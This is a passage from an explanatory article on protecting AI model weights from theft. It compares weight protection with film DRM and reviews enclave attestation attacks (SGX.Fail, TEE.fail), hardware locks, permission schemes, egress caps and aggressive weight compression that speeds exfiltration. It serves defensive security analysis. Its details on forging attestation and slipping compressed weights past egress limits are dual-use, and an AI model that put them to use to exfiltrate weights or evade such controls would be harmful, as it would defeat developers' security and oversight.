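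These exchanges take time. *EncFormer* (2026), which combines the two approaches, needs seven rounds of messages per layer. BERT-base has 12 layers, so on a slow connection with an 80-millisecond round trip, the computers would spend nearly seven seconds waiting for messages. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *From Models to Services* (2026) cites about five minutes per token with PUMA, a system that uses three computers. The survey adds that most tests use models no larger than BERT.

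Dividing the weights also protects them only if the operators of the computers don't collude, as *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) notes. A customer who controls all the computers can put the shares back together. The method suits a developer who splits a model between two independent data centres, because an intruder would have to break into both. It can't protect a model that runs entirely on one customer's premises or offline on a phone.

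Developers who want to run large models on other people's machines therefore have a strong practical reason to prefer enclaves. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a throughput loss of only 4 to 8% for language models run inside enclaves on H100s.

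## Tying weights to a small secret with enclaves and locks

A developer who uses an enclave can give the customer an encrypted weight file of any size and then guard only a short key, much as a Blu-ray publisher does with a film. Protection is harder for an enclave than for a film player, because the enclave must also keep the decrypted weights hidden for as long as the model runs. Other proposals do without a full enclave, either by tying the weights to the quirks of a particular chip or to permissions that the owner issues, or by hiding only a small part of the model.

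### How an enclave receives the key

Before releasing the key, the developer needs evidence that the machine at the other end contains a genuine enclave running the right program. Engineers call this check remote attestation. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues (2022), in *SGX.Fail*, explain how it works in SGX (Software Guard Extensions), an enclave technology that Intel built into many of its processors:

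1. The processor computes a hash of the program in the enclave, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. A special Intel enclave on the same machine signs a statement containing the hash. It signs with an attestation key, a secret that the processor obtains from Intel.
3. The company that owns the secrets forwards the statement to Intel's server, which checks the signature and reports whether the machine has known security flaws.
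4. If the company accepts the result, it sends its secrets to the enclave in encrypted form.

For a model, the secret in the last step is the key to the weight file. The enclave decrypts the weights internally, so the machine's owner sees only encrypted data.

The arrangement depends on the attestation key staying secret. Someone who extracts it can sign a false statement about a program that runs outside any enclave, and the developer's server would then send the weight key to that program.

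Large models also need a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing, so the protection has to cover both the main processor and the GPU. Current servers use Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine instead of one small program. Software in the virtual machine checks a signed statement from the GPU, sets up an encrypted connection and sends the weights across. The GPU decrypts them and blocks the rest of the computer from reading its memory. Nvidia shipped the H100 with this feature in 2023, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. Cheng and colleagues thought enclaves were unsuitable for models with billions of parameters because they believed no commercial GPU offered one, but that reason is now out of date.

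Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4 to 8% loss, at which an operator with 100 H100s would need four to nine more to serve the same number of users.

### Ultra HD Blu-ray on the PC

The film industry has already tried this approach. For Ultra HD Blu-ray, AACS LA replaced its broken scheme with AACS2. According to the Chaos Computer Club's summary of a 2023 talk, AACS LA kept the new specification secret and made manufacturers sign strict confidentiality agreements. To play the discs on a PC, customers needed CyberLink's PowerDVD software and an Intel processor with SGX.

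PowerDVD downloaded its AACS2 keys from CyberLink's server after remote attestation, just as an enclave would receive the key to a weight file. Van Schaik and colleagues took a PC that lacked security updates and extracted its attestation key with an attack that other researchers had published. They then ran CyberLink's download program outside SGX and used the key to sign false attestation statements for it. The server accepted these and sent real device keys, which the researchers used to play an unmodified Ultra HD disc on a Linux computer without SGX. They considered AACS2 itself well designed and blamed the failure on its dependence on SGX.

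CyberLink could have refused to send the keys, because Intel's server had flagged the machine as out of date. But refusing would have shut out many paying customers. SGX updates reach users through motherboard makers, who took about 52 days after a flaw was published to offer a fix for half of their products. Owners then often had to install it by hand. For comparison, van Schaik and colleagues cite a study of ordinary software in which 78.8% of security flaws had a fix by the day they became public. On their website, *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, they predicted that CyberLink would probably keep accepting outdated machines.

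An AI developer with a few large customers can be stricter, because professional administrators can install an update within days and the contract can require them to. But strictness only helps if the chipmaker reports the flaw promptly. When researchers published a serious flaw in several Intel processors in August 2022, Intel at first planned to keep vouching for unpatched machines until March 2023. After van Schaik and colleagues reported a successful attack, Intel moved the date up to November 2022 for some of those machines. In the meantime, a developer who accepted only machines with Intel's highest rating would still have accepted vulnerable ones.

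Relying on one chip feature also caused trouble for honest customers. Intel dropped SGX from its Core processors starting with the 11th generation, and according to an Intel support page, PCs with these newer processors can't play Ultra HD discs.

### Attacks with access to the memory

A chipmaker can fix some flaws with an update, but an update does little against someone who opens the server and attaches equipment to its memory. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, four of whom had also worked on SGX.Fail, published such an attack, *TEE.fail*. They placed a device between the processor and its DDR5 memory, the type used in current servers, and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they built the device from off-the-shelf parts for less than $1,000. Earlier estimates had put such equipment at around $170,000.

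Memory encryption protects data only if an observer can't recognise repetitions. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that researchers matched some encrypted values with their plaintext and compiled a kind of dictionary. They obtained keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines. WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published a few weeks earlier, had worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended such attacks to Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6.

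The researchers did not have to break into the GPU, because Nvidia's protection relies partly on the processor next to it. SecurityWeek explains that an attacker with stolen attestation keys can run AI programs without any enclave protection. If a developer's server accepted such a machine as safe, it would send the machine the weight key.

A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, adds that the attack took about 15 minutes. The researchers forged a TDX statement describing a nonsensical program, and it passed the check at Intel's highest trust level. They demonstrated this on test systems, and these accounts give no sign that a criminal has used the method. But the post says Intel can't fix the memory encryption with an update, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable.

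Neither chipmaker promised a fix. Intel said its enclaves were never meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. This position is defensible if the threat is hackers on the internet or other users of the same cloud service, because neither can touch the server. But it leaves a serious gap for a developer who installs a model in a customer's server room, because the enclave is supposed to keep out the customer's staff, who can touch the server whenever they like.

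Some attacks don't need equipment on the memory bus. Unmitigated Risk lists one from 2024, HyperTheft, that extracted a model's weights by observing patterns in encrypted data. A developer should therefore expect more successful software attacks, even if it trusts the people who guard the building.

An enclave is still useful in the developer's own data centre. An intruder who gains an administrator's password over the network can't simply copy the weights from memory, and the developer can use locks, cameras and guards against anyone who tries to open a server. The protection is weakest on premises that someone else controls, which is where the developer most needs it.

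### Locking weights to a chip

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, looked for lower-overhead ways to make a stolen model useless on unauthorised hardware. They assume the thief has the complete weight file and knows the model's architecture, but has no authorised hardware. They exclude attackers with physical access to an authorised machine, and state that none of their methods provides security on its own.

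Their "hard" locks work much like encryption. The software measures a property that varies between chips, such as how many clock cycles a long series of additions takes. It uses the result, called a fingerprint, as a key to encrypt or shuffle the weights, and stores only the scrambled version on disk. When the machine loads the model, it measures the fingerprint again and restores the original weights in memory. Clifford and colleagues tested this on ResNet18, a small network that sorted pictures into ten categories. It classified 95.4% of them correctly with the right fingerprint and 10% with a wrong one, which is no better than guessing.

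Clifford and colleagues also found a way to slow down a thief who tries one fingerprint after another. With ordinary encryption, a wrong guess produces evenly spread numbers, whereas real weights cluster around zero, so the thief can reject the guess almost at once. Their method reshapes the weights before encryption so that a wrong guess also produces plausible weights. The thief then has to run the model on test data to check each guess.

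The result still depends on how many fingerprints are possible. The clock measurement gives at most 20 bits, or about a million possibilities. For the small test model, Clifford and colleagues put the cost of trying them all at 1.3 seconds per guess, so

1.3 × 2²⁰ seconds ≈ 16 days

of processor time. A hundred processors could finish in about four hours. Each guess would take longer with a large model, but the thief may not have to guess, because chips of the same type can share a fingerprint. Two Nvidia cards built on the same chip, the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 8000, gave identical results. A fingerprint from the random state in which a chip's memory starts up is far better. It offers more than 256 bits, far too many to guess, and can differ between individual chips, although Clifford and colleagues note on a later poster that it needs firmware support that does not yet exist.

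Even a perfect fingerprint fails against someone who can read an authorised machine's memory. The original weights are there once the model has loaded, and a copy made at that point will run anywhere and can be retrained freely. A hard lock is therefore useful against someone who steals a backup or intercepts a download, but offers little protection against the owner of an authorised phone or server. Ordinary encryption also protects a stolen backup, but a hard lock doesn't require the developer to manage keys or buy special security hardware.

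### Making a model fail on the wrong hardware

"Soft" locks leave the weights readable but make them work badly in a format that unauthorised hardware is likely to need. One format uses quantisation. Another uses pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero and so saves work on chips that can skip the zeros. The developer retrains the model to make this total as small as possible:

total = error in the permitted format + λ × (ε − error in the forbidden format)²

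The first part keeps the model accurate for authorised users. The second part pushes the model's error in the forbidden format towards a high value ε, and λ sets how much this second part counts. Clifford and colleagues used ε = 5 and λ = 1.

In one test, ResNet18 reached 93% accuracy in the permitted format, but pruning half of its weights cut accuracy to 10%. Quantisation gave mixed results. Locking a model against one 8-bit number format while permitting another reduced accuracy by 41 percentage points, to 47%, even for authorised users.

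A thief has several ways around a soft lock. Retraining restored most of the accuracy of image models locked at 50% pruning after about five passes through the training data, though models locked at 5% and 25% did not fully recover. Adding random noise to the weights, which takes almost no computing, also restored much of the accuracy in some cases. The thief can also leave the lock in place and imitate the permitted format in software. Clifford and colleagues tried this with OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Imitating the pruned format cut its speed on one GPU from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens per second, and imitating quantisation caused a similar loss. A thief who has avoided the cost of training might accept that slowdown.

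The thief doesn't need to watch an authorised machine, because they can buy a chip that supports the permitted format. Several commercial AI processors, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, can skip zeros. Soft locks may discourage casual copying, which is the use Clifford and colleagues recommend. The models they tested were small, and most were image classifiers, so it isn't clear how well the locks would work on a frontier language model.

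Other researchers put the secret in the user's input instead of the hardware. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Staining and Locking Computer Vision Models Without Retraining*, lock an image model by changing a small number of its weights. The user unlocks it by adding a small patch to the corner of each picture. This takes little effort, but anyone who sees one authorised picture can copy the patch onto others.

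### What a perfect lock would have to withstand

Cheng and colleagues set a much higher standard called OML, in which models are open-access, monetizable and loyal to their owner. Anyone may download an OML model but needs a separate permission for each question. The user sends the owner a short code computed from the question, and the owner signs it with a secret key. The model gives a good answer only if this signed permission matches the question.

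Two games define security. In both, the attacker has the complete model, can inspect and change everything inside it, and can obtain permissions for up to N questions. The attacker then receives a new question, x, without permission for it. Let M be the original model.

- Model extraction resistance: before seeing x, the attacker must build a separate model M′ that needs no permission. The attacker wins if M′(x) is close enough to M(x).
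- Permission forgery resistance: the attacker must invent a permission for x. The attacker wins if the protected model accepts it and gives an answer close enough to M(x).

A model is secure if every attacker with reasonable computing power has only a small chance of winning either game. The attacker watches authorised answers being produced, so a model with both properties would stay secure even if the attacker observed an authorised machine. It would also withstand retraining, because M′ can be any model the attacker builds from the protected one. Neither kind of lock that Clifford and colleagues tested comes close to this standard. An attacker who reads an authorised machine's memory wins the extraction game against a hard lock, and a soft lock doesn't involve permissions.

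Cheng and colleagues prove that no model can meet the standard against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions, because the answers alone eventually reveal what the model does. They also derive a limit on the number of answers:

N < c × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures how complex the model is, ε is the error that the attacker can tolerate, δ is the attacker's chance of failure, and c is a constant. An attacker who wants to halve the error needs about four times as many answers. The formula shows how the limit changes, but it doesn't give a usable number because the paper has no values of c or d for a real language model. An owner would still have to ration permissions, which is awkward for a business that sells answers.

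No known way of building an OML model is both fast and provably secure. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose an interim version, OML 1.0, that doesn't stop copying. The developer trains secret question-and-answer pairs into the model, and companies that host it pay a deposit and promise to report every use. Inspectors then put the secret questions to public services. If a company hides a fraction α of its use, the chance that it escapes n independent tests is

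(1 − α)ⁿ

With 10% hidden and 50 tests, that is about 0.5%. In trials on a model with about 7 billion parameters, the developers could add roughly 1,000 pairs with almost no loss of accuracy. When they added up to 2,000, at least half survived ordinary retraining. The method can expose a company that publicly breaks its licence, but a state or criminal group that runs the model privately pays no deposit and gives inspectors nothing to test.

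### Hiding only part of the model

Phones and laptops often have a small enclave but no GPU that can work inside it, so several research groups have split the model between the enclave and the ordinary GPU. The enclave does the light steps, and the GPU does the large multiplications with disguised weights. According to *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), the enclave then removes the effect of the disguise from the results.

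For example, suppose the weights are 3 and 5 and the inputs are 2 and 4, so the correct result is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The enclave multiplies both weights by a secret number, 7, and gives the GPU 21 and 35. The GPU computes 21 × 2 + 35 × 4 = 182, and the enclave divides by 7 to get 26. Real schemes disguise whole matrices in more elaborate ways.

Unlike a stolen copy of a model disguised only in software, a stolen copy of these weights gives wrong answers because it lacks the part in the enclave. The device again protects a large file with a small secret, and most of the computation runs at nearly full speed.

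But the disguise has to hide the weights from someone who can study them for as long as they like. In the example, 21 and 35 are still in the same ratio as 3 and 5. Developers often build their own models from public ones, so an attacker can compare the disguised weights with the public ones. *MirageNet* (2026) describes how attackers can identify the disguised weights in earlier schemes and recover them. Combining this recovery with training on the model's answers produced near-identical clones. Disguising only some of the weights didn't help, because the disguised ones stood out from the rest.

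The attacks have continued through 2026. A February paper, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, examines schemes in which the enclave prepares its random numbers in advance to save time. In September, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* presented another attack, Collapse, on earlier disguises. MirageNet proposes a new split that may hold up better, but so far the field resembles white-box cryptography.

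An attacker can watch these schemes run without breaking the enclave, since the device's owner has access to the GPU and its memory. The attacker also doesn't have to recover every weight exactly if a little retraining is enough to fix a roughly correct copy.

### The price of a broken enclave

When van Schaik and colleagues obtained PowerDVD's device keys, they could open the Ultra HD discs that those keys covered. AACS LA can still protect future discs by revoking the keys.

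A developer has no such remedy once a thief has decrypted the weights. A customer who already has the encrypted file needs to forge only one attestation to receive the key, and can then store the decrypted weights outside the enclave permanently. The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

Van Schaik and colleagues found a similar problem in the Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its users' transactions private. Every enclave on the network held the same 32-byte secret, and the researchers extracted it from their own server. The network then shut out vulnerable machines and began work on a way to change the secret. A new secret can protect later transactions, but anyone who had copied the old one could still read everything recorded under it. The researchers advise companies to use SGX as one defence among several.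 An AI developer following that advice would assume that the enclave may fail when deciding whether to install a model on a customer's premises.

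## File size, and what a smaller or incomplete copy is worth

A thief who has broken into a data centre or tricked a key server still has to copy the weights out. For a large model this can take hours or weeks, which may give the developer time to notice. A 128-bit media key is only 32 hexadecimal characters long, and someone could read it aloud in half a minute.

### How long a transfer takes

Engineers measure network speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so

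transfer time = size in bytes × 8 / speed in bits per second

A 60 GB film contains 480 billion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) carries a billion bits each second, so transferring the film takes 480 seconds, or 8 minutes. The table also gives times for 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), which is 100 times slower.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
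| Content key | 16 bytes | Less than a microsecond | 13 microseconds |
| The small model in Chrome | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 53 minutes |
| Film | 60 GB | 8 minutes | 13 hours |
| Trillion-parameter model, 8 bits per weight | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| The same model, 16 bits per weight | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |

Servers often have connections of 1 Gbit/s or more, and at that speed a thief could take a terabyte in a few hours. Size therefore protects weights only if the developer keeps the outgoing connection slow or watches it closely. RAND likewise claims only that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent.

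### Limiting what leaves the data centre

An egress cap limits how much data may leave a data centre or server. Anthropic introduced one in May 2025 with its Claude Opus 4 model. If an unusually large amount of data starts leaving the systems that hold the weights, security software can block the traffic. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the cap as "preliminary" and more experimental than the more than 100 other security measures the company introduced. Anthropic said it expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out undetected, even after compromising much of the rest of the system.

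A cap on outbound data can still work after an intruder has got past defenses such as passwords and software updates. Anthropic's cap also gave the company a reason to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which it says improved its ability to detect attacks. A streaming service can't protect its films this way, because its business is to send them out. A cap also can't stop anyone from taking a 16-byte key.

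Anthropic was still using egress limits in February 2026, when its risk report put them first in a list of ten notable controls. The limits were meant to slow the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights and make it easier to detect. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's next report listed them again, but the public version left out caveats on six of the ten controls without indicating which six. Throughout this period, Anthropic said its protections were aimed at criminals, corporate spies and similar attackers. It did not claim they would stop the most capable states, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

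A stricter measure is an air gap, where the machines holding the weights have no connection to outside networks. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that this might eventually become necessary. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. According to its safety roadmap, by October Anthropic had built prototype environments to find out how much isolation would slow its staff, and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

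Even an isolated model has to send answers to its users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) says that the data flowing in and out of providers' data centres often amounts to hundreds of gigabytes a day. At 300 GB a day, a service would take less than a week to send out as much data as a two-terabyte model contains. A cap on outgoing data that allows this traffic could therefore also allow a thief to copy the weights out slowly.

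### A model's size and its lifetime output

The cap would be much stronger if everything a model ever wrote took up less space than its weights. The developer could then limit total output to less than the size of the weights, and nobody could get the whole file out over the network, however long they waited. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, February 2024) argues that this may be almost achievable for a developer's best model.

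Greenblatt starts from the rule of thumb that a developer who wants the most capable model for a given amount of computation should train it on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For a trillion-parameter model, that is 20 trillion tokens. He expects such a model to process at most 10 to 100 times that number in use, and perhaps fewer than in training, because a developer who expected much heavier use would have gained by spending more on training. Most of these tokens are text that the model reads, which enters the data centre and so doesn't count towards the cap.

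Suppose that the model writes 20 trillion tokens over its lifetime. An uncompressed token takes up about 16.6 bits, so the total is

20 trillion × 16.6 bits ≈ 42 TB

or about 21 times the size of the two-terabyte weight file. Greenblatt proposes to close this gap by compressing the answers with the help of a weaker model that the developer can afford to lose. One copy of the weaker model sits beside the valuable one, in an inner data centre, and another sits in an outer data centre that deals with users. Both copies make the same prediction of each next token, so the inner data centre only has to send enough information to correct the prediction. If the weaker model gives the right token a probability p, this takes about

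log₂(1/p) bits

When a language model is used to compress text, a token to which it assigns a 90% probability takes 0.15 bits, while one at 1% takes 6.6 bits. Greenblatt thought an average of 0.1 bits per token was plausible in an optimistic case. At that rate, 20 trillion tokens would take up 250 GB, an eighth of the size of the weight file.

The weakest part of the argument is the estimate of how much text a model generates. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day in February 2024. At that rate, roughly 133 billion tokens a day, OpenAI would have produced 20 trillion tokens in five months. But the figure covers all of OpenAI's models, and cheap ones may have generated much of the text. Greenblatt accepts that the scheme suits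 a developer's strongest model better than its most heavily used one.

He put the chance at about 25% that upload limits could, fairly cheaply, force a thief to get past the data centre's physical security. He gave 60% to the weaker claim that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence. Both figures are guesses, and he says he isn't a security expert. They cover cases where the answers take up somewhat more space than the weights. In such a case, a thief would have to take over much of the outgoing traffic for a long time to get the weights out, and users might notice that their answers had got worse.

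### Making the answers smaller

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested how far answers can be compressed. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic. Compressing real chatbot conversations with a general language model of 7 billion parameters shrank the text to 18% of its original size. Small add-ons trained on particular subjects brought this down to 9%, or 10% when the software had to guess the subject from the user's question. On competition mathematics, asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it reduced the text to about 3.4 to 3.9% of its original size, with little effect on accuracy.

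The paper's most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem, asks a larger one, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and uses the answers to revise its work. Only the answers need to be sent, because the computer that runs Opus can also run a copy of Haiku to generate the same questions.

The table applies these ratios to the 42 TB of answers in the example. The tests used different kinds of text, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

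| How the answers leave the inner data centre | Share of original size | 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 100% | 42 TB |
| Compressed with a general model | 18% | 7.5 TB |
| Compressed with subject add-ons | 9–10% | About 4 TB |
| Rewritten briefly, then compressed | 3.4–3.9% | 1.4–1.6 TB |
| Ten yes-or-no answers per problem | 0.06–0.37% | 25–150 GB |

Only the last two methods shrink the answers below the two terabytes of the weight file, and the yes-or-no method isn't ready to replace ordinary answers. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, it corrected 23 to 72% of Haiku's mistakes in the easier tests and 7 to 38% in the harder ones. The 72% comes from only 12 problems. Haiku often did almost as well when it answered its own questions, correcting 19% of its mistakes rather than 23% on school mathematics, and 36% rather than 38% on short programming tasks.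 On one set of competition problems, it did better alone. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, which it couldn't in real use.

Both copies of the smaller model must also produce exactly the same output, or the receiver can't reconstruct the message. Small differences between processors can make the outputs differ. Rewriting and ordinary compression look more useful for now, though ordinary compression also requires an exact match.

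Rinberg and colleagues suggest putting the tightest limits on outgoing data from the most capable models and letting a smaller model write the full answers for users. They argue that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever method they use. This is true, but 10 GB is a tight limit for a two-terabyte file only if the thief needs the file at its original size. They assume that weights are generally harder to compress than text, and acknowledge research aimed at making weights easier to compress.

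### Where size stops helping

A thief with physical access doesn't need the network. Two-terabyte portable drives fit in a pocket, and one that writes a gigabyte per second can copy the whole file in 33 minutes. Greenblatt's plan therefore includes a building with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups of five and watch one another. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief has no physical access, so their analysis leaves out removable drives. Anthropic's roadmap says that its work on isolated environments did not focus on corresponding physical security. In October 2026 the company added a separate goal for the physical security of data centres because it was building more of its own.

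A cap also works only if the developer controls the network. On a customer's premises, the customer's administrators can remove any limit on their own connections, and someone who has decrypted the weights there can copy even two terabytes of them to another machine in the same room. When the model runs on a user's phone or in a browser, the developer has already sent the user the file.

Anthropic requires its cloud partners to have security equivalent to its own. In 2025 it listed measures such as access approval, logging and protection against insiders. Bandwidth limits aren't on the list, though it may not be complete. A developer that offers its model through several cloud companies needs a working bandwidth limit at each of them, since a thief will look for a company without one.

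Small secrets get through any practical cap on outgoing data. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) similarly concludes that a related defence, checking whether outgoing answers really came from the model, could slow the bulk theft of weights but not prevent the theft of small secrets. One such secret is the key to an encrypted weight file, which is all a thief needs if a customer or a careless backup service already holds the file. Another is the model's architecture, which RAND considers small enough for an engineer to memorise.

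Some companies' weights are small secrets too. Instead of training a whole model, a company can take a public one and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. The subject add-ons that Rinberg and colleagues used are adapters of this kind. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, such an adapter consists of two thin matrices with 4,096 × 16 numbers each:

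2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072

An adapter for a matrix of 16.8 million weights can have just 0.8% as many weights. At that proportion, an adapter for Llama-3-8B would take up about 125 megabytes, and a thief could send it over a 10 Mbit/s connection in 100 seconds. The thief wouldn't need to steal the base model's weights because they are already public.

An intruder may also use the model on the developer's own hardware, without the developer's monitoring, and never copy the weights. Greenblatt considers this much less harmful than theft, though still a serious problem. It is like using a compromised film player without ever finding the key. The developer can end this misuse by shutting the intruder out, but that wouldn't stop anyone from using a copy held elsewhere.

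### A key with some bits missing

An incomplete media key is worth either almost as much as the whole key or nothing, depending on how many bits are missing. With even one wrong bit, a modern cipher turns the film into meaningless data. But if the attacker knows most of the key, a computer can try every possibility for the rest. With m missing bits, there are

2ᵐ possible keys

An attacker who knows which bits of a key are missing and can test a billion keys per second needs about a thousandth of a second to find 20 missing bits, 18 minutes to find 40, and 585 years to find 64, which is half of a 128-bit key. To this attacker, a key missing 20 bits is therefore as good as a complete one, but half a key is useless. CSS, the DVD scheme, had an effective key length of 16 bits, so an attacker had only 65,536 possibilities to test.

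A film loses value more gradually than a key. Pirates can shrink a 50 GB film to a tenth of its size, and many viewers will still watch it. Weights are more like the film in this respect, because a model can still work when each of its numbers is slightly wrong.

### Fewer bits for each weight

Quantisation can go well below the four bits per weight of the earlier example. With two bits, each weight can take only one of four values, and the average can fall below one bit if several weights share a code. Developers normally quantise a model to make it cheaper to run, so the smaller version has to work quickly as it stands. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief doesn't need it to. The thief can accept a badly damaged copy, restore it to full size and retrain it once, as long as this costs far less than training a model from scratch.

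They tested this on two open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. After compressing each model, they retrained it for a limited time and gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. They also measured its loss on ordinary web text. A lower loss means the model predicts the next token better.

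| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score (%) | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| | 1.5 | 10.7-fold | 48.5 | 3.22 |

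At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model's score fell by only 1.6 percentage points, while AQLM, an established quantisation method, left it at 23.5%, no better than guessing. The retraining used 1 billion tokens, about 0.014% of the 7 trillion on which Alibaba had trained the original. Brown and colleagues gave the same retraining to a model with random weights, and it scored 25.6%, so the compressed file must have preserved most of what the original model had learned.

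Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression without a loss of performance on the test. But 16 divided by 1.15 is 13.9, and the loss on web text rose by 0.41. Since the loss is a logarithm, this means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of

e^0.41 ≈ 1.5

A multiple-choice test can miss this kind of damage. The experiment also did not include long programming tasks or extended reasoning, and the ability to do these is much of the reason to steal a frontier model.

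The larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse, losing 9.3 points at 2.26 bits per weight, about half the compression of the smaller model's best result. At 3.01 bits, the new method had no advantage over AQLM, which scored 65.6%. The comparison between the two models isn't quite fair, because Qwen2-7B got only 50 million tokens of retraining, a twentieth as many as Qwen2-1.5B. More retraining might have recovered more of the lost points.

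At 1.5 bits per weight, Qwen2-7B scored 48.5%, below the 56.5% of the uncompressed Qwen2-1.5B. Someone who stole the larger model in this form would have been better off downloading the smaller one. Likewise, someone who steals a frontier model gains very little if a free model is as good as the compressed copy, so the copy is worth most when the stolen model is far ahead of anything public.

### The claim of 100-fold compression

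The paper's summary describes 16-fold to 100-fold compression with minimal trade-offs. Its evidence for the upper end comes from Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which Brown and colleagues compressed to 0.1 bits per weight. This 160-fold reduction would shrink a trillion-parameter model to 12.5 GB. But they measured only the weight error, the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. They lacked the resources to run full evaluations of the compressed Llama models.

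A small weight error is weak evidence that a model still works. Most weights are close to zero, so if a typical weight is 0.02, a file of zeros has an average squared error of only about 0.0004, even though the model would be useless. Brown and colleagues found that weight error fell as models got larger within Pythia, a family of research models, and they suggest that large models may be easier to compress. If so, that would be bad for developers, but the tests of what a compressed model could still do covered much smaller models. Those tests support reductions of roughly 5-fold to 14-fold at a moderate loss of quality.

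### Compressed weights and egress caps

Even a 14-fold reduction in file size greatly weakens a cap. At 1.15 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up 144 GB instead of 2 TB, and sending it over a 10 Mbit/s connection takes 32 hours instead of 18.5 days. In the earlier example, rewriting and compressing all the answers a model gives in its lifetime reduced them to about 1.5 TB, just below the size of the weights. If the thief can compress the weights too, the answers are again about ten times as large as the file the cap is meant to protect.

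Brown and colleagues estimated the effect for a model like GPT-4, which they assume has 1.8 trillion parameters and takes up 3.6 TB. In their scenario the developer already limits outgoing traffic and inspects it, so the thief can use only a small part of it. The time and the chance of success are

T = compressed size / data the thief can take per day

chance of escaping detection = (1 − p)ᵀ

where T is in days and p is the chance that the developer detects the theft on any given day. They set p at 0.1% and assume 32-fold compression. The table uses their upper limits for what a thief could take from two kinds of service.

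| What the service sends to users | Thief's daily limit | Time for full file | Time for compressed file | Chance of success, full | Chance of success, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% | 83% |
| Text and pictures | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% | 99.6% |

Without compression, theft from the text service is hopeless; with it, theft is likely to succeed. But 32-fold compression leaves half a bit per weight. That is slightly more compression than the harshest setting tested on Qwen2-1.5B, at which the model had already lost eight points on MMLU. The thief would get a file out, but the model might not be very good.

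The result also depends heavily on p, the developer's chance of noticing the theft each day, which is a guess. If p were 1%, the thief's chance of getting the compressed text-service file out would fall from 83% to 15%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't raise the risk of detection when the thief is more active, and ignores the computing needed to compress the weights inside the data centre, which the developer might notice.

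Pictures and video need far more data than text, so a cap that allows for them is much looser. One cheap precaution, suggested by Brown and colleagues, is to separate the servers that hold the language model from those that send finished pictures or speech to users. The language model's servers then need to send only text, so the developer can tightly cap how much they send.

Extra training to resist compression made the weights only 3 to 10% harder to compress, which is of little use when a thief can shrink the file 14-fold.

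### Missing layers and experts

A heavily quantised copy contains an approximation of every weight. If the developer interrupts a transfer, the thief may instead have exact copies of some weights and none of the others. Brown and colleagues assume that such a partial copy is "far less valuable" than a complete one, and their calculation counts a theft as a failure if the developer discovers it before the transfer finishes.

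An incomplete copy of a language model may still be usable. Each layer takes in and produces a list of numbers of the same length, so software can skip a missing layer by passing the list straight to the next one. The model still runs, although its answers may be much worse. Engineers sometimes remove layers on purpose to make a model cheaper to run, then retrain what remains.

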